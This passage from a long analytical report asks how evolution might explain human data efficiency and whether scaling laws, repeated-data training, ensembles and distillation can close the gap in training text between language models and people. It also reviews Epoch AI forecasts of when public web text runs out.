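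The genome can't list the brain's connections, but it could still hold a lot of knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that everything an adult knows about English amounts to 12.5 million bits, which would take up 0.2% of the human genome. They put grammar at 697 bits, which would fit into about 350 DNA letters. The genome's limited capacity therefore can't settle whether grammar is innate.

### Rules instead of a list

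A short rule can wire a large brain. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors" produces a grid of any size. Other rules use chemical tags, so that a neuron with one kind of protein on its surface connects to neurons with a matching kind.

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck" and suspects it is useful. A short set of rules can't include every detail of an ancestor's surroundings, so evolution would tend to keep the rules that work in many environments. He points out that the human genome could have been much bigger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large.

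Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested the idea on artificial networks. One network, with about 600,000 parameters, learned to recognize handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, represented the genome. It predicted the strength of the connection between any two neurons in the large network from their labels. The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one's predictions, and repeated the cycle.

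A large network built this way recognized 94% of digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one and 10% for guessing. On a harder task, sorting color photographs into ten categories, a network compressed 92-fold got 76% right before further training, compared with 89% after full training.

The compressed networks started with higher scores than networks with random connections, but they did not learn faster. The learning curves matched once the researchers allowed for the higher starting score. On new tasks, starting from the compressed digit network slowed learning to recognize clothes, but starting from the compressed photograph network cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Starting from an uncompressed network helped just as much with the house numbers but required passing on 92 times as many parameters.

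This shows that a small set of rules can produce a network that works from the start. But the tasks were simple, and the compression was far less than the 620,000-fold reduction the human genome would need.

### What babies know

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that human babies start with some knowledge too. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) describes six systems of "core knowledge", for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. In one experiment, newborns heard a series of syllables while looking at a group of objects. When the choice was between 4 and 12, they looked longer if the number of objects matched the number of syllables, but they could not tell 4 from 8.

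Animal experiments can rule out learning more thoroughly. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson and colleagues built a "visual cliff", a platform with a small drop on one side and what looked like a large one on the other, both covered by glass. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they were in the light, so they can't have learned to avoid it by seeing drops or falling down them.

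Some researchers dispute what the experiments with babies show. Vincent Reid suggests that babies may learn from light that reaches them in the womb. Karen Adolph and Mark Schmuckler object to drawing rich conclusions from how long babies look at things. Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, replies that most of the dark-reared animals were also in darkness before birth, and that experiments on reaching support the findings about objects. The dark-reared animals are good evidence that evolution can supply such knowledge, but weaker evidence that it gave people all six systems.

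Babies' early knowledge is sparse. When ten-month-olds saw a toy duck and a shoe appear in turn from behind a screen, they showed no surprise if removing the screen revealed only one object. Core knowledge may help a baby pick out and follow objects, but the baby still has to learn almost everything about what particular objects are.

The genome may also provide practice instead of knowledge. Before mice have seen anything, their retinas produce patterns of activity that resemble what an animal sees as it moves forward. Spelke suggests that similar activity might prepare babies to perceive objects. A short genetic program could generate a lot of this practice, and estimates of what a child sees after birth don't include it.

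### Learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks evolution left most of the brain untrained. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, starts out producing signals no more useful than random ones. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run.

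A brain that learns from scratch can still have built-in structure. Byrnes thinks evolution supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns and at what age. But he rejects "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex starts with useful skills.

Part of Byrnes's evidence is that the cortex has a similar structure throughout, although it handles tasks as different as vision and planning. A single learning method that receives different inputs would explain this. He also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, which seem to mix nearby signals at random. Other cells would have to learn what the mixtures meant before they could use them. This evidence is indirect. Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is hard for others to check.

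Spelke's findings partly fit this division. Newborns see a partly hidden rod as one object only when it moves in rapid jumps, which suggests they use the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem. Her system for places fits less easily, because it depends on the hippocampus, which Byrnes says learns from scratch. Zador notes that young rats form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest. Byrnes could reply that the rats learn the map very quickly, or that life in the nest prepared them.

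If Byrnes is right, the parts of the brain that handle most language and reasoning contain almost no knowledge at birth, so evolution's main contribution to these abilities is the way children learn.

### Rewards that teach

Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, has a "hunch" that children learn so well because of their loss functions, the rules that score what a learner does. He told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that AI researchers have neglected these rules. Pretraining usually relies on a single loss function, but Marblestone thinks evolution built many, for different parts of the brain, that switch on at different ages.

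This would explain how such a small genome could matter so much. Patel pointed out in the interview that a reward function can be a single line of computer code. A thousand lines of 50 characters each would come to 50 kilobytes, or 1/15,000 of the genome.

A good training signal could also let a child learn from much less data. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, in which an infant starts with an inborn tendency to notice when one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the infant learns to recognize hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can find faces can learn to tell where someone is looking. That would help a child work out which object a parent is naming. The models trained on head-camera video had no such help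 in matching words to objects.

Marblestone's evidence includes a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. In his theory, these areas produce the training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different parts of a brain region involved in learning. But Marblestone admits that the theory is "far from validated in its details". Regions that control hunger, sleep and body temperature might need many specialized cells even if they sent no training signals to the cortex.

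### Few bits, long search

Patel's argument about the genome's size counts against the claim that evolution stored a trained network. But a short rule can take an enormous amount of experience to find. A six-digit safe code contains only about 20 bits and can be passed on in seconds, yet a thief may need a million tries to find it.

Shuvaev's experiment is similar in this respect. Compression left the researchers with only 2,000 parameters to store for the small network, but they still needed thousands of labeled digits to find good values for them.

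Zador says evolution drew on the experience of "quadrillions of individuals", but doesn't show how he got this figure. If each life counts as one piece of data, a quadrillion lives come to about 30 times DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens. If each life counts as a gigabyte of sights and sounds, they total about 15 billion times as much data as DeepSeek's text. The lower figure is closer to what natural selection can use, because an animal's memories die with it and selection acts on how many offspring it leaves.

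Neither figure is a good estimate of how much search evolution needed to find the way people learn. Much of its search went into livers, immune systems and other things an AI model doesn't need. The last steps may also have been short, since Marblestone says a tiny number of genes separates people from chimpanzees. But those genes depend on a brain that took far longer to evolve.

Evolution also can't have supplied most of the knowledge in an AI model's training text. No ancestor's survival depended on knowing Python or Roman history, so people have to learn these from scratch. If evolution explains why they need less text than a model to do so, it must have made them better learners.

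Patel's second reply to the objection is that even after pretraining, AI models need far more teaching than an educated person for each new skill. If evolution had only given people a head start, as compression did for Shuvaev's networks, pretraining should have let the models catch up. But a better way of learning would help with every new skill, however much the learner already knew. This pattern therefore fits Patel's own suggestion, that evolution found good settings and loss functions, better than the idea that evolution acted as pretraining.

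### Repeating the search or skipping it

If engineers have to repeat evolution's search, a person's lifetime data is a large underestimate of what it will take to build the first AI that learns like a person, which is why some forecasts also estimate how much computation evolution used. But the search would not have to use much distinct text, because engineers could test every learning rule by training a model on the same lifetime's worth of words. A million tests at Patel's 200 million tokens each would process 200 trillion tokens, about six times DeepSeek's total, but would need only 200 million distinct tokens. Engineers would also need some fresh text to check that the winning rule worked on more than that one sample.

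Finding the rule would then mainly take computing power, and developers would have to do it only once, because they could use the rule in every later model. They also have faster methods than natural selection. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both of their networks by calculating how each parameter affected the error, while evolution works only through which animals reproduce. However, rewards for behaviors such as following a parent's gaze might be impossible to test on text alone, so the search could require simulated worlds or robots.

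Engineers may skip much of the search by working out good rules themselves. Convolutional networks, a common design for vision, use the same small detectors at every position in an image. A network that has learned to recognize an ear in one corner can therefore recognize it in another without new examples. Zador regards this as the kind of inborn constraint that evolution would produce, and says the design came partly from research on the visual system.

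Good designs don't have to come from the brain. Zador told Middlebrooks (2024) that transformers bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. But transformers need far more text than people do, so their success doesn't show that engineers can easily find the rules behind human data efficiency.

Byrnes expects the brain's learning rules to be fairly simple. People invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like the problems their ancestors faced, so he thinks their learning must rely on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things consist of smaller things. He adds that engineers could copy the more complicated details from neuroscience. Still, simple rules can be hard to find, and he would not be surprised if it took five years or a hundred to understand these parts of the brain well enough.

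The work would be harder if Marblestone is right that children's efficient learning depends on many separate rewards. But engineers would probably not need all of them, since an AI model can learn to talk without an instinct to flinch at spiders.

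## Can larger models or better training methods close the gap?

Larger models usually need less text to reach a given loss, so building much larger ones could narrow the data gap. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with the perhaps 5 trillion parameters of a leading model. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, models might match human data efficiency once they are 10 or 100 times larger. Patel rejects this idea because, by the standard scaling law, even an infinite number of parameters would reduce the data a model needs only about tenfold.

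Better training methods have achieved savings of about the same size in small experiments. Neither approach comes near to closing the 165,000-fold gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens and the 200 million that Patel estimates for a person.

### What unlimited parameters would save

The scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues. People usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team trained to test it:

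L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. A and B set the sizes of these terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from more than 400 training runs and published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the data cuts the third term by about 18%.

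Patel's figure of about ten comes from asking how much data a model could do without if its parameters were free:

1. The computing power for training is roughly proportional to N × D. On a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger has to train on 1% less text. This lowers the parameter term by about α% and raises the data term by about β%. At the best split the two changes cancel, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
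2. The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term vanishes. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started.
4. The data term shrinks in proportion to D^β, so the model can manage with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data.

The published constants give a saving of 8.5, but they contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants made the fit worse. The corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, reduce the saving to 7.1.

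Both answers assume that the developer began with the best split between parameters and data, which the corrected fit puts at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays nearly the same at every scale because α and β are almost equal. But developers often train small models on far more text, since small models are cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,900 per parameter. Most of the loss it could still eliminate is due to its small size, so it has more to gain from added parameters than a model with the best split.

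| Constants | Data saved, starting from the best split | Data saved, starting from 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 8.5 times | 55 times |
| Published, unrounded | 8.5 times | 78 times |
| Corrected | 7.1 times | 166 times |

Even cutting the data requirement by a factor of 166 would leave the model needing 90 billion tokens, or 450 times a person's 200 million. Under the corrected fit, an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens in a single pass would only match a model with about 55 million parameters, less than half the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on 1.4 billion tokens.

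### Why the formula is unsafe at these sizes

The three answers for Llama differ by a factor of three, although all the constants describe the same experiments. Those experiments used at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion tokens is about 30 times the most they tested, and infinite data is an even larger extrapolation. The constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate B at 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula fits the original runs well, but its predictions for larger runs get worse the further those runs are from the ones used to fit it.

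It is also unclear which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active at a time. By the corrected formula, unlimited parameters would cut its data needs by a factor of about 8 if all 1.6 trillion count and about 77 if only the active ones do.

The formula also assumes that size and data reduce the loss independently, so a larger model gets no more out of each extra token than a small one. *Skaling* (2026) compares this formula with one in which size and data interact. When both formulas were fitted to a restricted set of runs, the interacting formula's errors on the most distant predictions were about a sixth as large. When they were fitted to the full set, they did about equally well. If size and data do interact, the saving from unlimited parameters could be quite different from 7 or 8.

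### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model reads each token once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, extended it to repeated text by treating each further pass as worth less than the one before. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that, as a result, U tokens of text are never worth more than (1 + R) × U new tokens, however many passes a model makes. R is a constant that researchers estimate from experiments. If R were 10, a million passes over 1 billion tokens would be worth no more than 11 billion new tokens.

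*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that in Muennighoff's experiments, training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further passes soon faded. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding computer code to the training text further stretched the supply, by about a factor of two.

Real models do worse with repetition than this formula predicts. After enough passes, a model starts to overfit, memorising details of its training text that don't carry over to other text, and its loss on unseen text goes up. Muennighoff's formula predicts that loss falls with every pass, partly because the team left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting it.

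### Two ways to prevent memorising

*Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) looked for the best model that could be trained on 200 million tokens of web text if computing power were unlimited. That happens to be the amount Patel estimates a person takes in while growing up.

They began by tuning the ordinary approach. Models did best with four or eight passes, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, so simply making the model larger stopped helping. The lowest loss was 3.75. (This loss and those below are in natural units, each of which is about 1.44 bits.)

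Kim and colleagues next strengthened weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if many examples push it away from zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise quirks of the training text. The largest models did best with about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, the loss kept falling as models grew, and they estimate that it would approach 3.43 as the number of parameters increased without limit.

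They also tried ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. The models start from different random parameters and read the text in a different order, so they make somewhat different mistakes. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than 3.43, the estimate for a single model of unlimited size. The estimated loss for an ensemble with an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size, was 3.17.

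The ordinary approach would need 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17. People usually quote the 5.17 figure, but it describes an ensemble nobody could train. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it did as well as the ordinary approach would with 3.75 times as much data. With better weight decay alone, the best single model did as well as the ordinary approach would with 2.09 times as much.

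Using an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every model in it has to process every prompt. But a company may be able to replace the ensemble with one model trained on its output, a technique called distillation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its advantage.

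### Slowrun and q0

In February 2026 the AI research company Q Labs launched *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a contest to train the best language model on 100 million tokens of web text. It ranks models by their loss on text kept aside for testing. Entrants in the unlimited track can use up to 64 H100 chips for a week, which is about 100,000 times the computation needed to train a simple model in a single pass over the text.

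The opening entry, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, had a loss of 3.402. A day later, averaging eight such models lowered it to 3.264. Entrants then improved the network, trained each model to imitate the previous one as well as predict the text, and ran some layers several times in a row. By 19 March the loss was 3.045, and Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. The company had initially put the contest's data efficiency at 2.4. By the reference losses Q Labs used later, the opening entry's data efficiency would already be about 3.9, so part of the rise from 2.4 to 10 may come from a change of baseline.

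Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, describe a cheaper way to build a large ensemble, also developed at Q Labs. It has three parts:

- **Snapshots.** Training raises and lowers the size of its adjustments in cycles of two passes each. Small adjustments let the model settle, and the program saves a copy. Large ones then push it somewhere different before it settles again. Two runs of 64 cycles produce 128 different models.
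- **Chain distillation.** Each copy learns to match the probabilities its predecessor gave to every possible next token, as well as to predict the actual text. These probabilities contain extra information, such as which wrong words were nearly right.
- **Learned weights.** A small sample of unused text determines how much each copy counts in the average. The best selection often includes copies that do worse individually but make up for the others' mistakes.

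Mandal and colleagues converted the result to data efficiency using reference losses from Nanochat, a simple language model trained in several sizes on 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The table gives their results, along with figures calculated the same way for two simpler runs from the paper.

| Training on 100 million tokens | Total passes | Loss | Tokens Nanochat would need | Data efficiency |
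|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanochat | 1 | 4.73 | 100 million | 1 |
| One model with 1.8 billion parameters | 1 | 3.80 | 230 million | 2.3 |
| The same, with more passes | 4 | 3.37 | 400 million | 4.0 |
| Eight separate models, averaged equally | 256 | 3.05 | 1.0 billion | 10.0 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.00 | 1.2 billion | 12.0 |
| q0, with more and longer runs | 960 | 2.99 | 1.3 billion | 12.9 |

Much of the factor of 12.9 therefore comes from the choice of baseline. A single model making four passes, with no ensemble, already gets a factor of 4, and developers who were short of text would surely do at least that. Against that baseline, q0's factor is about 3.2. Kim's factor of 5.17 can't be compared directly with q0's 12.9, because Kim's baseline already included repeated passes.

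The last improvements also took many more passes. Going from 256 to 960 raised the data efficiency only from 12.0 to 12.9. Without chain distillation, the 256-pass version would have scored about 10.8.

### Do lower losses mean better models?

Kim and colleagues chose their best methods by loss alone, then tested their models on three sets of fairly easy questions about science and everyday physics. The best ensemble did about 9% better on average than the best model trained in the ordinary way. On the same three tests, q0 averaged 66.0%. Nanochat would need 1.6 billion tokens to match that score, or 16 times as much text as q0 had. The factor of 16 is imprecise because Nanochat's scores rise slowly at that point. It would be 13 if q0 had scored one percentage point lower, and 19 if q0 had scored one point higher.

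These results are good evidence that the methods improve more than just the loss, but they don't show that a model can learn to program or hold a conversation from 100 million tokens. On ARC-Easy, one of the tests, q0 answered 49% of the grade-school science questions correctly.

Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever a model learns later, including, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, through reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A method that halves the text needed for pretraining may therefore not reduce the need for the hundreds of experts Patel says companies hire to teach each new skill.

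### Do the gains last with more text?

Almost all of these experiments are tiny by industry standards. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains throughout. Curves fitted to their results predict that the gains would continue at larger scales, though the researchers call this analysis preliminary. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) went up to 3 billion tokens, which is still 11,000 times less than DeepSeek used. It also reports that the best results can require an impractical number of training steps. These steps have to happen one after another, so buying more chips doesn't always help.

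*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) is less encouraging than Kim's extrapolation. It found that using more computing power to train on a fixed dataset helps less as models grow and as the amount of text per parameter increases. If this trend continues, a factor of 12.9 at 100 million tokens could be much smaller at 33 trillion.

*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) also found a modest gain, in a test with far more text. Its model has about 700 million parameters and sends its data through the same layers twice. It needed 233 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 400 billion, about 1.7 times as many. But each token took about twice as long to process, so reaching the same loss would have taken around 16% more computing time, even with less text.

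Q Labs is more optimistic about scale. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier recipe for training on repeated text should eventually get worse with more computing power. At 100 million tokens, its loss would fall to 3.35 and then rise. The paper's own recipe increases weight decay for larger models and more passes through the text, and adds ensembles when they become worthwhile. Its loss was 3.27 with the same computing power and fell below 3.20 with ten times as much.

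In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) use this work to argue that current models are far too small. Under the Chinchilla law, a model should have one parameter for every 20 tokens of training data. A person has about 500,000 synapses for every token of language, a ratio 10 million times higher. They extended Baron's formula to 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10^29 operations, where the recommended ensemble has about 7,000 times as many parameters as it would under the Chinchilla law.

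Their proposal avoids Patel's limit of about ten, because that limit applies to models that read each token once and are not averaged. But Baron's experiments used no more than 400 million tokens, so the formula would have to hold for 12,500 times as many. The computing budget is also about 10,000 times what DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining seems to have used, counting active parameters. If computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, a single training run would reach that amount in about six years. The comparison with the brain shows that people have many synapses and learn from few words, but not that the synapses are the reason.

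The same methods have worked on other kinds of data. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) reports matching standard models trained on up to 56 times as much data for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. These factors are larger than any for text, but they don't suggest that language models are about to make a similar jump. When extra data barely lowers the baseline's loss, even a small improvement can equal the effect of many times more data. In one run on molecules, averaging the snapshots gave a loss of 0.5935, compared with 0.6095 for ordinary repeated training. Still, after further training, the models did better on all eight practical tasks in a standard set than a molecular model trained on about 350 times as much data.

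If q0's factor of 12.9 held at DeepSeek's scale, the gap of 165,000 would shrink to about 13,000. Also applying the largest saving from unlimited parameters, a factor of 166, would reduce it to about 77. But this counts part of the saving twice, because q0 already uses a very large model for its amount of text. Some of the remaining gap may also exist because a model learns more than a person does, and no training method would remove that part.

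### Less data or less computing

Data efficiency differs from compute efficiency, which is how little computing power a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. q0 improves data efficiency but worsens compute efficiency. Its 960 passes total 96 billion tokens, about 75 times as many as Nanochat would process to reach the same loss. A developer with plenty of text would have no reason to train a model this way.

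Improvements in compute efficiency can be much larger. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretrained model using about 50 times less computing power. The comparison used loss on private code, research papers and mathematical reasoning. The saving can come from using fewer parameters, less text or both. If it were split evenly, Magic's model would have been trained on nearly 5 trillion tokens, about a seventh as many as DeepSeek's. That would still be 23,000 times a person's total.

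### Better text or better methods?

Estimates of past progress also mostly measure compute efficiency. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms multiply compute efficiency about sixfold a year. Another of their estimates is threefold, with a range from 1.5 to 64. Ho's Epoch AI article *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that the numbers rest on limited data and doubtful assumptions. It adds that most of the improvement might come from better training text, in which case "algorithmic progress" would be a misleading name for it.

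In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of how a model is built and trained from the effect of the text it is trained on. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known way of building and training a model, starting with GPT-2's, and a public collection of text. They trained small models on every combination of the two and compared them on ten sets of fairly easy questions, because they couldn't use loss to rank models trained on different texts.

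Over the six years, better text reduced the computing power needed for a given score 12.0-fold, while better models and training reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. At Ho's lower estimate of threefold a year, the reduction over the same period would be more than 700-fold.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their total is so much lower. Many improvements to models matter only at large scale, where they stop training from breaking down or let it use more chips. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, about a millionth of DeepSeek's. Small models also have little room for useless material, so they probably benefit more from carefully selected text than large ones. The split of 12.0 to 3.7 is therefore good evidence that selection helps small models, but weak evidence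 about the most advanced ones.

A 12-fold saving in computing power would reduce the amount of training text only about 3.5-fold if it were split evenly between parameters and tokens. The amount of text that someone has to write would fall by even less, because most of the newer collections are selections from the same huge archive of web pages. A developer who keeps the best tenth of the archive trains on less text but still needs the whole archive to choose from, whereas people can choose what to read without going through trillions of words first.

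Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better methods could explain this, but so could more computing power or more code in the training data. Outsiders can't tell whether the newer models are more data-efficient without knowing how much text OpenAI used to train each one.

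## When would data run short, and how much would human-like efficiency change the date?

Forecasters predict when developers will run out of text by comparing the amount of usable text with the amount the largest models train on, and projecting how fast each will grow. The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2024 that developers will most likely have used all the suitable public text by 2028. A tenfold gain in data efficiency would postpone the shortage by about two and a half years. Human-like efficiency might postpone it by more than a decade, though it could not supply information that nobody has recorded.

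### The 2022 forecast

In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024. They expected lower-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050. They estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers and half from the web.

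The predicted date was about right for the amount of text, since Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. But models kept improving and datasets kept growing. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than curated collections, which made the supply of high-quality text about five times larger, and that a model could make several passes over the same text with little loss, which effectively multiplied the supply by another two to five.

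Villalobos and colleagues warned that their forecast assumed no major advances in data efficiency, an assumption they called unrealistic. They gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040. That number came from a poll of Epoch's own staff, not from the model.

### Three hundred trillion tokens

The revised forecast, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, starts with the whole indexed web and makes two adjustments:

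1. **Stock.** Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes a token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
2. **Quality.** Filtering experiments suggest that 10% to 40% of web text is worth using once duplicates are gone. At 20%, about 100 trillion tokens remain.
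3. **Repetition.** Muennighoff's experiments suggest that repeated passes can make a text worth 3 to 15 times as much as a single pass. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper limit to 5, because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes. At a factor of four, the 100 trillion tokens are worth 400 trillion.

These middle values are only illustrative. The published estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That estimate includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once, so the distinct text behind it is probably only 60 to 100 trillion tokens.

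The estimate leaves out images and video, as well as private messages, which would be hard to use legally. Villalobos and colleagues put the web's video at 1,350 trillion tokens, counting each second as 30 tokens. At that rate, the 16,000 waking hours in LeCun's example of a four-year-old would amount to 1.7 billion tokens of visual data, far less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens of text. Both this comparison and LeCun's, which was in bytes, depend almost entirely on the conversion rate.

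The supply of public text grows by between 0% and 10% a year. The amount of training data used has grown much faster, increasing 2.4-fold a year among about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of how much text developers would need to make the best use of their growing computing power. They estimated an 80% chance that developers would fully use the stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

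Text would run out sooner if developers train small models on more of it than the Chinchilla law recommends, as they often do. The stock would last until 2027 if they used five times the recommended amount, but would have run out in 2025 if they used 100 times.

### Datasets in 2026

Epoch AI also keeps a list of the datasets used to train notable models. The largest total published by a developer rose from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 a year later. Another year at the same pace would have raised it to about 86 trillion, but DeepSeek reported only 33 trillion in 2026.

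This could be an early sign of a shortage, but DeepSeek also has less computing power than the leading American companies, which mostly keep their token totals secret. Epoch lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025. Epoch may have inferred that figure rather than counted the text, since it is close to the result of a calculation using Epoch's estimate of the model's training computation and its number of active parameters.

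Researchers were still relying on Epoch's forecast in 2026. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue uses the 300-trillion-token figure to argue that developers will soon reach the limits of public text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites Epoch's work for the claim that public text will run out within a few years.

Data can run short earlier in a single language. Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of web content (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If that share also holds for Epoch's 510 trillion tokens, the indexed web contains about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. But a model can learn facts and reasoning from English text and use them in Chinese, so a developer doesn't need a separate 33 trillion tokens for each language.

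Companies are also looking for text outside the web. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article from July 2026 about AI companies buying used books in bulk, describes single orders of 1,000 to a million books. A million books of 100,000 words each would contain about 130 billion tokens, or 0.4% of DeepSeek's total, so such purchases make more sense for getting better text than for getting much more of it.

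### How computing power determines demand

Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Under the Chinchilla law, training makes the best use of computing power at about 20 tokens per parameter, so N is D/20 and the total becomes 0.3 × D². A run of 10^26 operations would then use about 18 trillion tokens to train a model with 900 billion parameters. Because D is squared, a developer needs 100 times as much computing power to make good use of ten times as much text.

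Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less computing power than that to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of them took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan as adding that many used "considerably less". It also cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone took even less.

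At 20 tokens per parameter, these models would have used less than 18 trillion tokens each, or 6% of Epoch's stock. But developers may use a much higher ratio. Commenter Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic used about 60 tokens per active parameter for some Claude models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 670. Its pretraining took only about 10^25 operations, but used nearly twice as many tokens as the 10^26 run in the example.

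| Operations | For comparison | Tokens at 20 per parameter | At 60 | At 670 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | More than most 2026 Claude models | 18 trillion | 32 trillion | 106 trillion |
| 10^27 | Roughly GPT-6 Astra | 58 trillion | 100 trillion | 330 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | Epoch's projection for 2028 | 410 trillion | 710 trillion | 2,400 trillion |

Kaplan's statement therefore makes an immediate shortage look less likely, but it doesn't give the amount of text Anthropic used or cover the largest training runs. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI needed nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra.

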